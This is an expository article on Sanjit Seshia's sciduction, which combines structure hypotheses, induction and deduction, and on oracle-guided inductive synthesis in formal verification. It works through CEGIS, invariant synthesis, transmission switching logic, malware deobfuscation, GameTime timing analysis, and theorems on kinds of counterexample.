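# Sciduction and oracle-guided inductive synthesis: Sanjit Seshia's theory of combining learning with verification

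## Verification, synthesis and learning from examples

Sanjit Seshia is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He works in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to establish what hardware and software will do. In *Sciduction* (2012), he proposed tackling the field's harder problems with "sciduction", his name for combining logical deduction, the field's traditional tool, with learning from examples and with an explicit assumption about the form of the answer.

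### Systems, environments and specifications

Testing runs a system on some inputs and checks the results. Formal verification aims to establish whether the system is correct for every input, and it starts from three mathematical descriptions. S is a model of the system, such as a circuit, a program or a controller. E is a model of the environment, meaning whatever lies outside the system and affects it, such as its inputs or the processor on which a program runs. Φ is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A verifier checks whether S, running together with E, satisfies Φ, written S‖E ⊨ Φ. If the answer is no, the verifier normally supplies a counterexample, an execution of the system that violates Φ and that an engineer can replay step by step. If the answer is yes, some tools also supply a proof.

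Synthesis starts with only E and Φ, and the task is to construct an S such that S‖E ⊨ Φ. Seshia describes this as a game between the system and its environment, in which the synthesizer looks for a winning strategy for S, one that satisfies Φ whatever inputs E produces. If such an S exists, the specification is realizable.

Soundness and completeness describe how far an engineer can trust these tools. A verifier is sound if, for any S, E and Φ, it answers yes only when S‖E ⊨ Φ. It is complete, in Seshia's definition, if it answers no whenever S‖E violates Φ. For a verifier that always stops with one answer or the other, the two conditions are equivalent, so the distinction matters only for tools that may run forever or give up. A tool that answered no to everything would meet both conditions, and other authors often require instead that a complete verifier answer yes whenever the property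 holds. The two terms differ more clearly for synthesis. A synthesizer is sound if every system it outputs satisfies Φ in E, and complete if it outputs at least one such system whenever one exists. Seshia considers soundness more valuable than completeness.

### Deduction and induction

Deduction applies general rules to a particular case, and its conclusions must be true if its premises are. Most verification tools work this way, and many rely on a solver, a program that decides whether a formula has a solution. A SAT solver handles formulas whose variables are only true or false. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver also handles formulas about numbers, bit strings and similar data. Barrett and Tinelli's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* defines the problem as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable with respect to some logical theory, such as arithmetic. Given the constraints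 x > 3, y > 0 and x + y = 5 over the integers, an SMT solver returns x = 4, y = 1. If the first constraint becomes x > 4, it reports that no solution exists. To verify a property with such a solver, one has it search for a violation. Any solution it finds is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property is proved. Seshia helped build this technology, and IEEE CEDA's biographical page, *Sanjit A. Seshia*, lists a Computer-Aided Verification Award for his work on the foundations of SMT solving.

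Induction goes the other way, from particular cases to a general rule, as machine learning does. In the lecture slides *Formal Inductive Synthesis*, Seshia (2016) gives a learner the points (0, 42), (1, 43) and (2, 44) and asks for a function of the form ax + b. The learner returns x + 42. The three points don't guarantee that a fourth would fit this function, and if the last point were (2, 45), no function of that form would fit all three. An inductive conclusion is at best likely, so induction seems out of place in a field devoted to proof.

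Despite its name, mathematical induction is a deductive method. To prove that a property always holds, one shows that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it.

### How verification contains synthesis

Another example from the same slides shows where the deductive method gets stuck. A system has two integer variables, x and y, which both start at 1. At each step it replaces both with x + y. The specification is that y is always at least 1. The run goes (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4), (8, 8) and so on, so the property is true.

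The obvious proof by mathematical induction still fails. The starting state satisfies the property, since y = 1. In the inductive step, we assume y ≥ 1 and must show x + y ≥ 1, which does not follow because x might be negative. A solver looking for a violation could return the state x = −5, y = 1, which makes the new y −4. The system never reaches this state, but the assumption y ≥ 1 does not exclude it.

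The remedy is to prove more. Take "x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1" instead. It holds at the start, and if it holds now then x + y is at least 2, so it holds for both variables after the step. The original property follows at once. A statement that passes both tests, at the start and across every step, is an inductive invariant (the word refers here to mathematical induction). In general, to prove a property φ one looks for an extra condition ψ such that

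- every starting state satisfies ψ and φ;
- whenever a state satisfies ψ and φ, so does the next state.

The choice of ψ is not unique. In this example, x ≥ 0 would also work, as would x = y, but x ≥ −5 would not. Finding a ψ that works is a synthesis problem within the verification problem. The artifact to construct is a formula, and its specification is the pair of conditions above.

For a long time, a person usually had to find the missing condition. Mora, Cheang and colleagues built this search into Uclid5, a verification tool from Berkeley, and described the work in *Synthesis in Uclid5* (2020). Their example, similar to the one above, is a model of the Fibonacci sequence that starts with a = 0 and b = 1. Each step moves b into a and puts the sum of the old values in b. The user wants to prove a ≤ b. The proof fails, again because a might be negative, so the user adds an unknown condition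 h(a, b) to the model and leaves the tool to find it. A synthesis engine returns a ≥ 0, which completes the proof. Mora and colleagues also published 25 synthesis problems drawn from existing verification tasks. All had small, known solutions, but the synthesis engines available in 2020 could not solve any of them.

Besides invariants, verification may require finding simplified models of the system, assumptions about the environment and auxiliary lemmas. Seshia observes that a human expert often has to supply at least the form of these before a proof succeeds. An extended version of his paper, *Combining Induction, Deduction, and Structure for Verification and Synthesis* (2015), treats "verification by reduction to synthesis" as a trend in its own right. Synthesis also depends on verification, because a verifier has to check what the synthesizer produces.

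### Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, is the best-known way of making a synthesizer and a verifier work together. It grew out of program sketching, in which a programmer writes the outline of a program, leaves holes for the difficult details and supplies a slow but clear version of the same function as the specification. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues including Seshia, gives the example of isolating the rightmost 0 in a string of bits, so that 1010 0111 yields 0000 1000. A programmer may remember that the fast solution involves adding constants, a negation and a bitwise AND, but forget which constants to add. The programmer then writes the sketch ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), and the synthesizer fills the holes with 0 and 1.

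Written as a formula, the problem is

∃c ∀x: Sketch(x, c) = Spec(x)

that is, find values c for the holes such that the sketch agrees with the specification on every input x. The "there exists" followed by a "for all" is what makes it hard. A SAT solver answers questions of the first kind only. The solver of 2006 therefore splits the work between two SAT solvers. The first looks for a c that is right on a small set of inputs, initially a single random one. The second looks for an input on which that c is wrong. If it finds one, the input joins the set and the first solver tries again; if there is none, c is the answer. Should the first solver ever find no suitable c, the sketch has no correct completion. With finitely many inputs the loop must stop, because each counterexample is new: the current candidate already handles all the old ones. The 2006 paper speaks of a "counterexample-driven"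 solver, and the name CEGIS appears in Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (2008), which extends the algorithm to concurrent programs.

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how the method works. The goal is to find a number c from 0 to 7 such that "x AND c" equals x mod 4, the remainder when x is divided by 4, for every x from 0 to 7. AND compares the binary digits of two numbers and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. The search starts with no examples.

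| Round | Values of c that fit the examples so far | Candidate | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 7 | 0 | x = 1 (gives 0, should be 1) |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | x = 2 (gives 0, should be 2) |
| 3 | 3, 7 | 7 | x = 4 (gives 4, should be 0) |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | none |

A counterexample can remove more than the candidate it refutes. The input x = 1 eliminates every even value of c, since an even number has a 0 in its last binary digit. The number of candidates removed depends on which counterexample the verifier returns. If it had refuted the first candidate with x = 7, for which the correct output is 3, only c = 3 would have remained, and the loop would have found the answer on its next attempt.

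The step from examples to candidate is induction, and it can produce bad generalisations. In Seshia's slides, the loop searches for a program that computes the larger of two numbers. It first proposes "return x", which the input (0, 1) refutes, and then "return y", which (1, 0) refutes. The third proposal is the constant 1, which is correct on both examples seen so far but wrong in general, and the input (0, 0) refutes it. The fourth candidate compares the two numbers and returns the larger, and it passes. A bad generalisation only adds another round, because the loop returns a program only after it passes the deductive check, so the synthesizer is sound if the verifier is.

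A sound loop can still be slow, because in the worst case it works through every possible input. Its practical success depends on the hypothesis that, for most sketches, a small set of inputs is enough to determine the solution. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, calls this hypothesis empirical and grants that one can construct sketches for which it is false. The largest test in the 2006 paper supports it. The sketch was one round of the AES encryption standard, with 32,768 unknown bits in its lookup tables. The loop needed 655 iterations, in which finding candidates took about 13 minutes and checking them took 66. The finished cipher ran within 10 per cent of the speed of a hand-tuned version.

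A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to Seshia's later work. For a program that counts the 1s in a 16-bit word, the solver took 1,594 seconds when the programmer left the loop count, masks and shift distances open. It took 22 seconds when the programmer specified only that the first shift is by one place and that each later shift is a multiple of the one before. The number of iterations fell only from 31 to 29. Nearly all the saving came from the search for candidates, which covered far fewer possibilities.

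### Three obstacles

CEGIS needs a specification precise enough to refute a candidate, a model of the environment in which to judge it, and a verifier fast enough to call repeatedly. Many engineering problems lack at least one of these, and the three obstacles Seshia named in 2012 correspond closely to these three requirements.

He begins with modelling. Engineers usually write E by hand, as constraints on the inputs or as an abstract state machine, and a mistake there can hide a real bug because the verifier checks the system only against the modelled environment. Components bought from another company may come without the details that a model requires. Modelling is hardest for quantitative properties such as time and energy. Whether control software always meets its deadline depends on the processor and its memory as much as on the program, and Seshia reports that modelling even a relatively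 simple microcontroller can take several months.

The second obstacle is that specifications are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent. Deciding when verification is finished therefore means deciding whether the specification includes enough properties, and the right ones. Incomplete specifications are a more serious problem for synthesis, because any system that satisfies the written specification Φ counts as correct, even if nobody wanted it. Experts can sometimes write a complete formal specification, but Seshia suspects that doing so takes more effort than designing the system by hand.

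The last obstacle is the computational difficulty of the decision problems. Seshia compares two tasks on combinational circuits, which have no memory. Industry routinely checks whether two such circuits are equivalent, although the problem is at the level of NP-completeness and has no known polynomial-time method. Building such a circuit from a finite set of components is Σ₂-complete, the level of "there exists … for all" questions like the sketching formula, and engineers had managed it only in very limited settings. For hybrid systems, which mix discrete switching with continuous physical change, both verification and synthesis can be undecidable when the physics is non-linear, meaning that no algorithm settles every case. Seshia argued that better SAT and SMT solvers would partly relieve this obstacle, but they cannot supply a missing environment model or specification.

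## Sciduction: combining induction, deduction and structure hypotheses

A program that learns from examples might supply the missing environment model or specification. Sciduction, short for "structure-constrained induction and deduction", is Seshia's scheme for using such a learner while keeping some form of proof. He introduced it in a Berkeley technical report in May 2011, put a revised version online in January 2012, and presented the work at the Design Automation Conference in San Francisco that June. The extended version, *Combining Induction, Deduction, and Structure for Verification and Synthesis*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in 2015. Susmit Jha, a doctoral student of Seshia's, used the scheme to synthesize programs and controllers in his 2011 thesis, *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION*.

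### The three components

An instance of sciduction is a triple ⟨H, I, D⟩.

The structure hypothesis H is an assumption about the form of the answer, defined formally as a set of candidate artifacts. It narrows C_S, the class of all systems that a synthesizer might output, to a subclass C_H. H and C_H can differ because the artifact may be only part of a system. For example, H might contain rules for changing gear, and C_H the complete transmissions that use such rules.

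I is the inductive engine, an algorithm that learns a member of H from examples. It often chooses its own examples and gets the answers from an oracle, which can be anything that responds to its queries, such as a solver, a running program or a person.

D is the deductive engine. It generates examples, labels them or finds candidates that fit them, and it must be "lightweight", meaning it solves an easier problem than the original. For Seshia, D counts as lightweight if it solves a strict special case of the original problem. If the original is decidable and the best known procedure runs in time O(T(n)), D also qualifies by being asymptotically faster, running in time o(T(n)). If the original is undecidable, D qualifies by solving a decidable problem. Seshia also allows a looser, practical sense of "easier", but prefers the theoretical one where it is available. Without such a condition,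 D could solve the whole problem by itself, making the other two components unnecessary.

Sciduction includes a structure hypothesis because a learner that assumes nothing cannot generalise. For example, there are 2⁸ = 256 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each number from 0 to 7. After seven examples, two functions still fit, and they disagree about the eighth number. With fewer examples, exactly half of the functions that fit give 1 on any given unseen number, so the examples still don't help predict its value. If the learner assumes that the function is 0 below some threshold and 1 from there on, only nine functions are possible, and two examples, 0 at the number 3 and 1 at the number 4, determine all eight values. Machine learning researchers call such assumptions inductive bias. Seshia quotes Tom Mitchell's textbook on the subject, according to which a learner without them "has no rational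 basis for classifying any unseen instances". Seshia therefore recommends that C_H be strictly smaller than C_S, although his definition permits a hypothesis that excludes nothing.

### Validity and conditional soundness

A narrow hypothesis helps only if it does not exclude every correct answer. Seshia calls H valid if, whenever a correct artifact exists at all, one exists within the restricted class:

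valid(H) ≜ (∃c ∈ C_S . c ⊨ Ψ) ⟹ (∃c ∈ C_H . c ⊨ Ψ)

Ψ is the specification of the artifact. In synthesis, it is Φ itself. In verification, it is the set of requirements on whatever artifact the proof needs, such as the two conditions an inductive invariant must satisfy. If nobody has written an adequate specification, Ψ is the "golden" one that the engineers would have in an ideal world, so validity depends partly on requirements they have not written down.

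A procedure P must then satisfy

valid(H) ⟹ sound(P)

P must be sound if its structure hypothesis H is valid. Seshia calls this conditional soundness, and he lets sound(P) include soundness with high probability. Conditional soundness is weaker than ordinary soundness because P can meet it and still return a wrong answer when H is invalid.

CEGIS never returns a wrong program, because it checks every candidate against the full specification. Sciduction lets the designer replace that check with an assumption, which is attractive when the check is impossible or takes too much computation. The designer must state the assumption explicitly and prove that it suffices. Seshia considers a procedure without such a proof a best-effort heuristic, though possibly an extremely useful one.

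### Changing gear

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Synthesizing Switching Logic for Safety and Dwell-Time Requirements*, addressed hybrid systems in which engineers know the physics of each mode but still have to decide when to switch between modes. Seshia illustrates their method with a three-gear automatic transmission. It has seven modes: neutral, and each gear once for accelerating and once for slowing down. A guard on each transition states the speeds ω at which the controller may switch. The efficiency of gear i is

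η = 0.99·exp(−(ω − a)²/64) + 0.01

with a = 10, 20 and 30 for the three gears. The specification requires an efficiency of at least 0.5 whenever the speed is 5 or more, and a speed between 0 and 60 at all times. The task is to find the guards. The physics is non-linear, so the general problem is undecidable.

The structure hypothesis is that each guard is a box with corners on a known grid. With speed as the only relevant variable, a box is an interval. The hypothesis also requires that the safe states for entering a mode form a box once the mode's other guards are fixed. The deductive engine is a numerical simulator. Given a mode and an entry speed, it simulates the mode and reports whether every state stays safe until the controller can switch out again.

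The learner finds the edges of the interval by binary search. Suppose it is looking for the lowest speed at which the car may enter second gear and has found that 20 is safe and 0 is not. It tries 10, which is unsafe because the efficiency there is only 0.22, then 15, which is safe, then 12.5, which is unsafe, and continues halving the gap. With a grid of 0.01, it takes eleven simulations to locate the lower edge and twelve more to locate the upper one, whereas testing every speed from 0 to 60 would take 6,001. Shrinking one guard can make another unsafe, so an outer loop repeats the search for all the guards until none changes.

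One can check the result by hand. In first gear, an efficiency of at least 0.5 requires exp(−(ω − 10)²/64) ≥ 0.49/0.99, which means (ω − 10)² ≤ 64·ln(0.99/0.49) ≈ 45.01. So ω can exceed 10 by at most 6.709, which gives an upper limit of 16.709. The published guard runs from 0 to 16.70. It starts at 0 because the efficiency requirement applies only from speed 5. For second gear, the same calculation gives 13.291 to 26.709, and the published guard is 13.29 to 26.70. At 13.29 the efficiency is about 0.4999, which is slightly too low, so a verifier would reject the guard as written, though the discrepancy may just be rounding in print.

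Seshia then requires the car to spend at least five seconds in each gear, which shrinks the guard for shifting up into second gear to between 13.29 and 23.42. This also agrees with the physics. The car's acceleration equals its efficiency, η, so integrating 1/η from 23.42 to 26.709 gives a time of about 5.0 seconds.

Binary search is safe here only because the hypothesis rules out gaps. If some vibration made the speeds between 18 and 19 unsafe, the search could skip them and return a guard that included them. But for this class of problems, the hypothesis provably holds if every state variable only rises or only falls within a mode and the grid matches the precision with which the system records values.

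The deductive engine is more questionable. Seshia argues that a simulator resembles a theorem prover because both solve constraints by applying rules. But the simulator's task, following one trajectory of a continuous system, is undecidable in general, so it counts as lightweight only in the sense that it is a special case of the synthesis problem. Seshia also has to assume an "ideal" simulator that always gives the right answer. The guarantee for the transmission therefore depends on a second assumption, about D, which is not in the formula for conditional soundness.

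### Programs from distinguishing inputs

The transmission had a short, precise specification, but there is no usable specification for recovering a readable program from obscured malware. The only description of what the code should do is the code itself, which its author has deliberately made hard to analyse. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) recover the program by running the code without analysing it. The number of runs needed depends on the function the code computes, not on how convoluted its text is.

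Jha gives a fragment from the Conficker worm with an endless loop, three flags called a, b and c, and four branches. For an input x, it does the following, where "<<" shifts a number's binary digits to the left, multiplying it by a power of two.

| Pass | Flags a, b | Operation | z afterwards | y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | z = y << 2 | 4x | x |
| 2 | 0, 0 | y = z + y | 4x | 5x |
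| 3 | 1, 1 | z = y << 3 | 40x | 5x |
| 4 | 0, 0 | y = z + y, then stop | 40x | 45x |

The fragment multiplies by 45, and one of its branches never runs. The synthesizer returned the four operations in the table as straight-line code, without the loop or the flags. Seshia reports that this took less than half a second.

The structure hypothesis is that some loop-free combination of components from a chosen library computes the same function. Jha's library for this example contained shifts and additions but no multiplication, because the obscured code contained none. The method starts with one or more random inputs and their outputs, then repeats three steps.

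1. An SMT solver finds a program from the library that fits all the data so far.
2. The solver looks for a second program that also fits the data, together with a "distinguishing" input on which the two programs differ.
3. If it finds such a pair, the original code runs on that input and the result joins the data. If not, the first program is the answer.

The procedure is sound if the library can express the original function. In that case, a program that computes the original function fits the data in every round, so once all the programs that fit compute the same function, that function must be the original. This argument doesn't require comparing the result with the original on all inputs.

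Suppose the library contains only additions and shifts by fixed amounts, so every program it can express multiplies its input by some constant. If the first random input is 0, the output is 0, which rules out no programs. Suppose the solver then finds 3x and 5x, which differ on the input 1. The original returns 45 for that input, so only programs that multiply by 45 remain, and the method stops after two examples.

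Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, later developed a general framework for synthesis with black-box oracles of this sort.

### Timing a program from a few runs

GameTime, which Seshia developed with Alexander Rakhlin, estimates how long a program can take on a particular processor without a hand-built model of that processor, which is the program's environment. Its structure hypothesis is that each segment of the program takes a basic amount of time, that a path's time is roughly the sum of its segments' times, and that the average deviation along any path is at most some number μ_max. To find the worst case, GameTime also assumes that the slowest path is slower than every other by a certain margin.

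If a path's running time is the sum of the times of its segments, measuring a few paths is enough to predict the rest. A common way to compute modular exponentiation, an operation used in cryptography, does extra work for each 1 in the exponent. An exponent with eight binary digits gives 256 paths. Let T₀ be the time when every digit is 0, and Tᵢ the time when only the i-th digit is 1. If only the first three digits are 1, the predicted time is T₁ + T₂ + T₃ − 2T₀. Similar sums cover the other paths, so nine measurements are enough. An SMT solver finds inputs that make the program follow the paths to be measured. In Seshia's experiment on a simulated StrongARM processor, GameTime measured nine paths and predicted the distribution of times over all 256 "perfectly". It also identified the slowest case, the exponent 255, which is eight 1s in binary. The method scales because the number of measured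 paths never exceeds the number of segments. In *Quantitative Verification of Embedded Software*, Seshia (2013) reports measuring fewer than 200 paths for a car's window controller that has about 7 × 10¹⁶.

For any δ > 0, GameTime decides correctly, with probability at least 1 − δ, whether the program can exceed a time limit. The number of tests it needs is polynomial in ln(1/δ), μ_max and the size of the program. As before, this guarantee holds only if the structure hypothesis is true.

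### When the hypothesis is false

Suppose the malware multiplies by 45 except when its input is 1000, which triggers something else. The small library of shifts and additions cannot express this function, but the method still stops after the inputs 0 and 1 and returns a program that multiplies by 45. That program is wrong in the case a security analyst most needs to know about. The method does detect other false hypotheses. If the malware computed x + 1, the input 0 would produce the output 1, no program from the library would fit, and the synthesizer would report failure. Seshia describes both outcomes.

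A failed invariant search does less harm than a failure in the malware example, because a deductive step checks each guess before it is accepted. In the earlier example of two variables that both become x + y, a search limited to conditions of the form y ≥ c would leave a true property unproved, because no such condition excludes a negative x. Seshia cites ABC, a hardware verification system that guesses invariants of a few simple forms, discards those that simulation contradicts and proves the others with a SAT solver. It may fail to verify a correct design but will not pass a faulty one.

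Seshia acknowledged in 2012 that he had no "systematic and general approach" to checking a structure hypothesis. When designers can neither prove the hypothesis nor reasonably assume it, he proposes verifying the finished result separately. This only partly solves the problem. One check at the end takes less computation than a check in every round, so it may be feasible where CEGIS is not. But for malware, the check requires proving the new program equivalent to the obscured one, which Jha considers practically infeasible, and for hybrid systems, the problem is undecidable in general. For GameTime, it would require the processor model that the method was meant to avoid.

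Examples can sometimes refute a structure hypothesis. Seshia's 2016 slides, which equate the structure hypothesis with a grammar for the permitted programs, include a search for a program that computes the larger of two numbers, x and y, using only x, y, constants, addition and subtraction. Any such program computes ax + by + c. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) force c = 0, a = 1 and b = 1, which gives 2 on the input (1, 1), where the right answer is 1. These four examples prove that the hypothesis is false. For malware with a secret trigger, no set of examples short of all possible inputs could prove that a structure hypothesis is true.

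The same asymmetry limits the most direct later attempt to test one of the three hypotheses. Because μ_max is hard to work out, even from a processor's documentation, Bundala and Seshia (2015), in *On Systematic Testing for Execution-Time Analysis*, compute the smallest deviation D for which some assignment of costs to segments would fit all the measured times. Since the true costs must also fit, D can never exceed μ_max. The measurements therefore refute any assumed value of μ_max smaller than D, but they cannot confirm a larger one, because an unmeasured path might deviate much more.

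Their results also show that the original guarantee can be very loose in practice. For one path of an automotive program, GameTime predicted 13,595 processor cycles, and the measured time was 8,106. This error is consistent with the hypothesis. Bundala and Seshia put GameTime's accuracy on that program at 26 times μ_max, and their D for it was 1,116, so the permitted error was at least 29,016 cycles, more than twice the prediction. Their own method gives tighter estimates with error bounds, and all the times they measured fell within those bounds. But the bounds use D in place of the unknown μ_max, so they are not guarantees either. More measurements improve the accuracy, and perfect accuracy requires measuring every path the program can take.

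### A method or a description

Many programs generalise from failures without being sciduction. When a modern SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it learns a new clause that prevents similar ones. Suppose a formula requires "not a, or b" and also "not a, or not b". The solver tries a = true, finds that b would have to be both true and false, and records "not a". Seshia classes this as deduction, because the new clause follows logically from the old ones, and notes that it involves no structure hypothesis. He also excludes a method by Srivastava and colleagues that synthesizes the inverse of a program from a selection of its paths, because although it uses induction, it is not guaranteed to be correct when the hypothesis is valid.

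Seshia later drew the line between induction and deduction differently. In *Synthesis, Verification, and Inductive Learning*, Seshia (2015) lists "lazy" SMT solving as inductive synthesis of lemmas, and his 2016 slides do the same. In lazy solving, a SAT solver treats statements such as x > 4 as true-or-false variables, and a second solver checks whether the assigned values are consistent with arithmetic. If the second solver rejects x > 4, y > 0 and x + y = 5 together, a new clause rules out that combination. This clause is a theorem of integer arithmetic, so by Seshia's 2012 reasoning it is also a product of deduction. The later classification makes sense only for the whole loop of proposing an answer, finding a counterexample and trying again.

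The definition is also broad enough to include established techniques. Seshia counts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement as sciduction, with a hypothesis that normally excludes nothing. This technique verifies a simplified model and adds detail whenever the simplification causes a false alarm. CEGIS qualifies as well. Seshia prescribes no particular way of combining the three components and calls sciduction a "lens" for seeing what existing techniques have in common. That description fits the dates, since GameTime (2008), the malware work and the transmission method (both 2010) all came before the name. He also wanted a framework for problems that CEGIS handles badly, and sciduction requires conditional soundness, which a loose analogy between techniques would not. Still, the scheme does not tell an engineer which hypothesis to choose or how to find a learner for it. Seshia soon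 gave the name less prominence. The title and abstract of *Combining Induction, Deduction, and Structure for Verification and Synthesis* omit the word "sciduction", and the abstract offers "a formalization of such an integration" instead.

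## Oracle-guided inductive synthesis and what counterexamples can teach

Seshia's definition of sciduction leaves open how the learner and the deductive engine exchange information. He and Jha later developed a theory of that exchange. In *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), they asked whether a synthesizer could learn more programs if its verifier returned better counterexamples. They then placed the question in a general framework in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), whose journal version appeared under the same title in 2017.

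### The problem and the dialogue

The framework treats a program as the set of its behaviours. An example is one behaviour, such as an input paired with an output, and E is the set of all examples. A concept is a set of examples. A structure hypothesis often determines the concept class C, which contains the concepts that the learner may propose. The specification Φ is the set of correct concepts. In most applications it would be enough to say which individual behaviours are allowed, but some security policies concern several behaviours at once. For example, one must compare two runs of a program to see whether a secret affects its output.

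The learner can get information about E and Φ only by querying an oracle. The oracle interface O defines the types of query the oracle accepts and the type of response to each. Formal inductive synthesis, written ⟨C, E, Φ, O⟩, is the problem of finding a concept in C that satisfies Φ, using only C and O.

Oracle-guided inductive synthesis, or OGIS, is the family of methods that solve this problem through a dialogue. Given the dialogue so far, the learner produces a candidate and its next query, and the oracle produces a response. The pair solves the problem if, from some round on, the candidate satisfies Φ and no longer changes. These are the main queries:

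| Query | The learner supplies | The oracle returns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | an example | whether it is positive (allowed) or negative |
| Positive witness | nothing | a positive example, if there is one |
| Counterexample | a candidate | an example that refutes it, if the oracle finds one |
| Correctness | a candidate | "yes", or an example that refutes it |
| Distinguishing input | a candidate and the examples it fits | another concept that fits them and an input on which the two differ, or "no" |

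The counterexample query is weaker than the correctness query, because an oracle that finds no counterexample has not shown that the candidate is correct. The framework can therefore cover problems whose verification is undecidable, and it can include falsifiers, which search for violations but cannot prove that there are none. A general-purpose verifier can also answer "crafted" queries, in which the learner makes up both the candidate and the specification.

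Jha and Seshia classify existing methods by their interfaces. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a finite automaton from membership queries and equivalence queries, which are correctness queries for problems with a single right answer. CEGIS uses positive witnesses and counterexamples. The method that recovered programs from malware uses positive witnesses, distinguishing inputs and membership queries, with an occasional correctness query when practical.

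The framework resembles the branch of machine learning theory that includes Angluin's work, but in that theory the oracle is part of the problem, and the learner must cope with any valid answers it gives. In formal inductive synthesis, the engineer chooses or builds the oracle and so can decide which valid answers it gives. Jha and Seshia list three more contrasts. Traditional machine learning tends to study specialised classes, such as linear functions or decision trees, design an algorithm for each class, and accept noisy data and some errors. Synthesis tends to look for general programs, reuse SAT and SMT solvers that weren't built for learning, and require a concept that fits every example and satisfies a formal specification. These are only tendencies, since L* counts as OGIS but is a custom algorithm for a specialised class with a black-box oracle.

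### Four kinds of counterexample

An engineer who can choose the oracle needs to know which counterexamples are most useful. The 2014 paper gives the example of learning a rectangle on a grid of integer points, with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The first candidate is the whole grid. If the verifier returns the wrongly included points nearest the centre, such as (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), they mark all four sides. A point such as (1000, −400) gives much less information about where the sides are.

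With finitely many candidates, CEGIS always reaches a correct one eventually, so Jha and Seshia turned to infinite classes. They number all possible behaviours and treat a program as a "language", a set of natural numbers. The candidates form an indexed family, which is a list of languages L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, with one procedure that decides whether any number belongs to any language on the list. In each round the learner receives a positive example, a member of the target language, and every member eventually appears. The learner also submits its candidate to the verifier, which looks for a number in the candidate but outside the target. If the candidate contains only members of the target but misses some, there is no counterexample, and the learner needs a positive example to discover the error.

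Counterexamples can make an unlearnable family of sets learnable. Suppose the target is either all the natural numbers or all but one. A learner that sees only positive examples can't tell which, because a number that hasn't appeared yet may appear later. With a verifier, the learner can propose the set of all natural numbers. If the verifier returns 17 as a counterexample, the target is every natural number except 17.

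Jha and Seshia compare four kinds:

- An arbitrary counterexample is any number in the candidate but outside the target.
- A minimal counterexample is the smallest such number. Debugging tools often look for the simplest failure in a similar way.
- A constant-bounded counterexample must be below a fixed limit B, as when a model checker examines only runs up to a certain length.
- A positive-bounded counterexample must be smaller than some positive example already seen. This models engineers who simulate a system only for as long as their known good runs.

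In the last two cases, the verifier returns nothing if every counterexample is too large. The learner may have unlimited memory, or it may have finite memory and keep only its current candidate and a finite amount of other information. The paper compares each kind with arbitrary counterexamples, according to the families that some learner can identify:

| Counterexamples | Unlimited memory | Finite memory |
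|---|---|---|
| Minimal | equally powerful | equally powerful |
| Constant-bounded | strictly weaker | strictly weaker |
| Positive-bounded | strictly weaker | incomparable: each can learn families the other cannot |

A learner identifies a language if it converges on it, even if it cannot determine that it has converged. For instance, if the target is the set of numbers from 0 to some i, a learner can always propose the numbers from 0 to the largest example so far. Its proposal will be correct from some round on, but it can never rule out a larger example. An engineer therefore can't use such a result to decide when to stop.

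The theorems also assume that the oracle answers correctly and that the verifier finds a counterexample within its bound whenever one exists. In the example with the missing 17, if the verifier overlooked 17, the learner would never correct its wrong answer. The CEGIS interface allows falsifiers, but the theorems do not cover one that misses violations unpredictably.

### Why minimal counterexamples add no power

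A learner that receives arbitrary counterexamples can work out the minimal ones for itself. Suppose it proposes the even numbers and the verifier returns 10. The learner then submits the one-element languages {0}, {2}, {4} and so on. If the verifier accepts the first three and rejects {6}, the minimal counterexample is 6. Positive examples keep arriving during the search, but the search is finite, so the learner can store them and process them afterwards.

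This proof assumes that the verifier will check one-element languages as candidates. Jha and Seshia's formal definition allows only members of the family, which may not include {6}. The extra assumption is reasonable in practice because a general-purpose verifier would check such candidates.

Jain and Kinber (2006), in *Iterative Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, had already proved the equivalence for learners with limited memory. They point out that their proof uses only the fact that a counterexample exists, not its value. A verifier that answers only "yes" or "no" would therefore work just as well if all that matters is what a learner can eventually learn.

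### What bounded counterexamples lose

One family of sets shows that both kinds of bounded counterexample are weaker than arbitrary ones. It contains the set of numbers from 0 to i for every i, and the set of all natural numbers. With arbitrary counterexamples, the learner first proposes all the natural numbers. If the verifier refutes this, the learner switches to proposing every number up to the largest example so far.

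With positive-bounded counterexamples, the verifier never returns a counterexample, because every number below an example already seen belongs to the target. The learner therefore has only the positive examples, and an opponent can choose their order to make it fail. The opponent presents the numbers 0 to 10, with repeats, until the learner proposes exactly that set, then adds the numbers up to 20 until the learner proposes the larger set, and so on. Either the learner fails on one of the finite sets, or it keeps changing its proposal forever while the examples run through all the natural numbers. The same argument works for a constant bound B if the opponent starts with a set that includes every number below B.

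Jain and Kinber use this family for the positive-bounded case. Jha and Seshia's 2015 theorems are true, but their proofs fail because they use families that are too easy to learn. For positive-bounded counterexamples, they use the sets 0 to i, without the set of all numbers, and observe that the verifier never returns anything. But the learner can identify these sets from positive examples alone. For constant-bounded counterexamples, they use the sets of all numbers above some i, which the learner can also identify from positive examples, since the smallest one eventually reveals i.

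### Bounded counterexamples as outside memory

The remaining entry in the table, "incomparable", is surprising because an arbitrary verifier could return any counterexample that a positive-bounded one does. Jha and Seshia nevertheless argue that the positive-bounded verifier can be more helpful to a learner with finite memory. Whether it returns a counterexample depends on which examples have already appeared, so the learner gets information even when it returns none.

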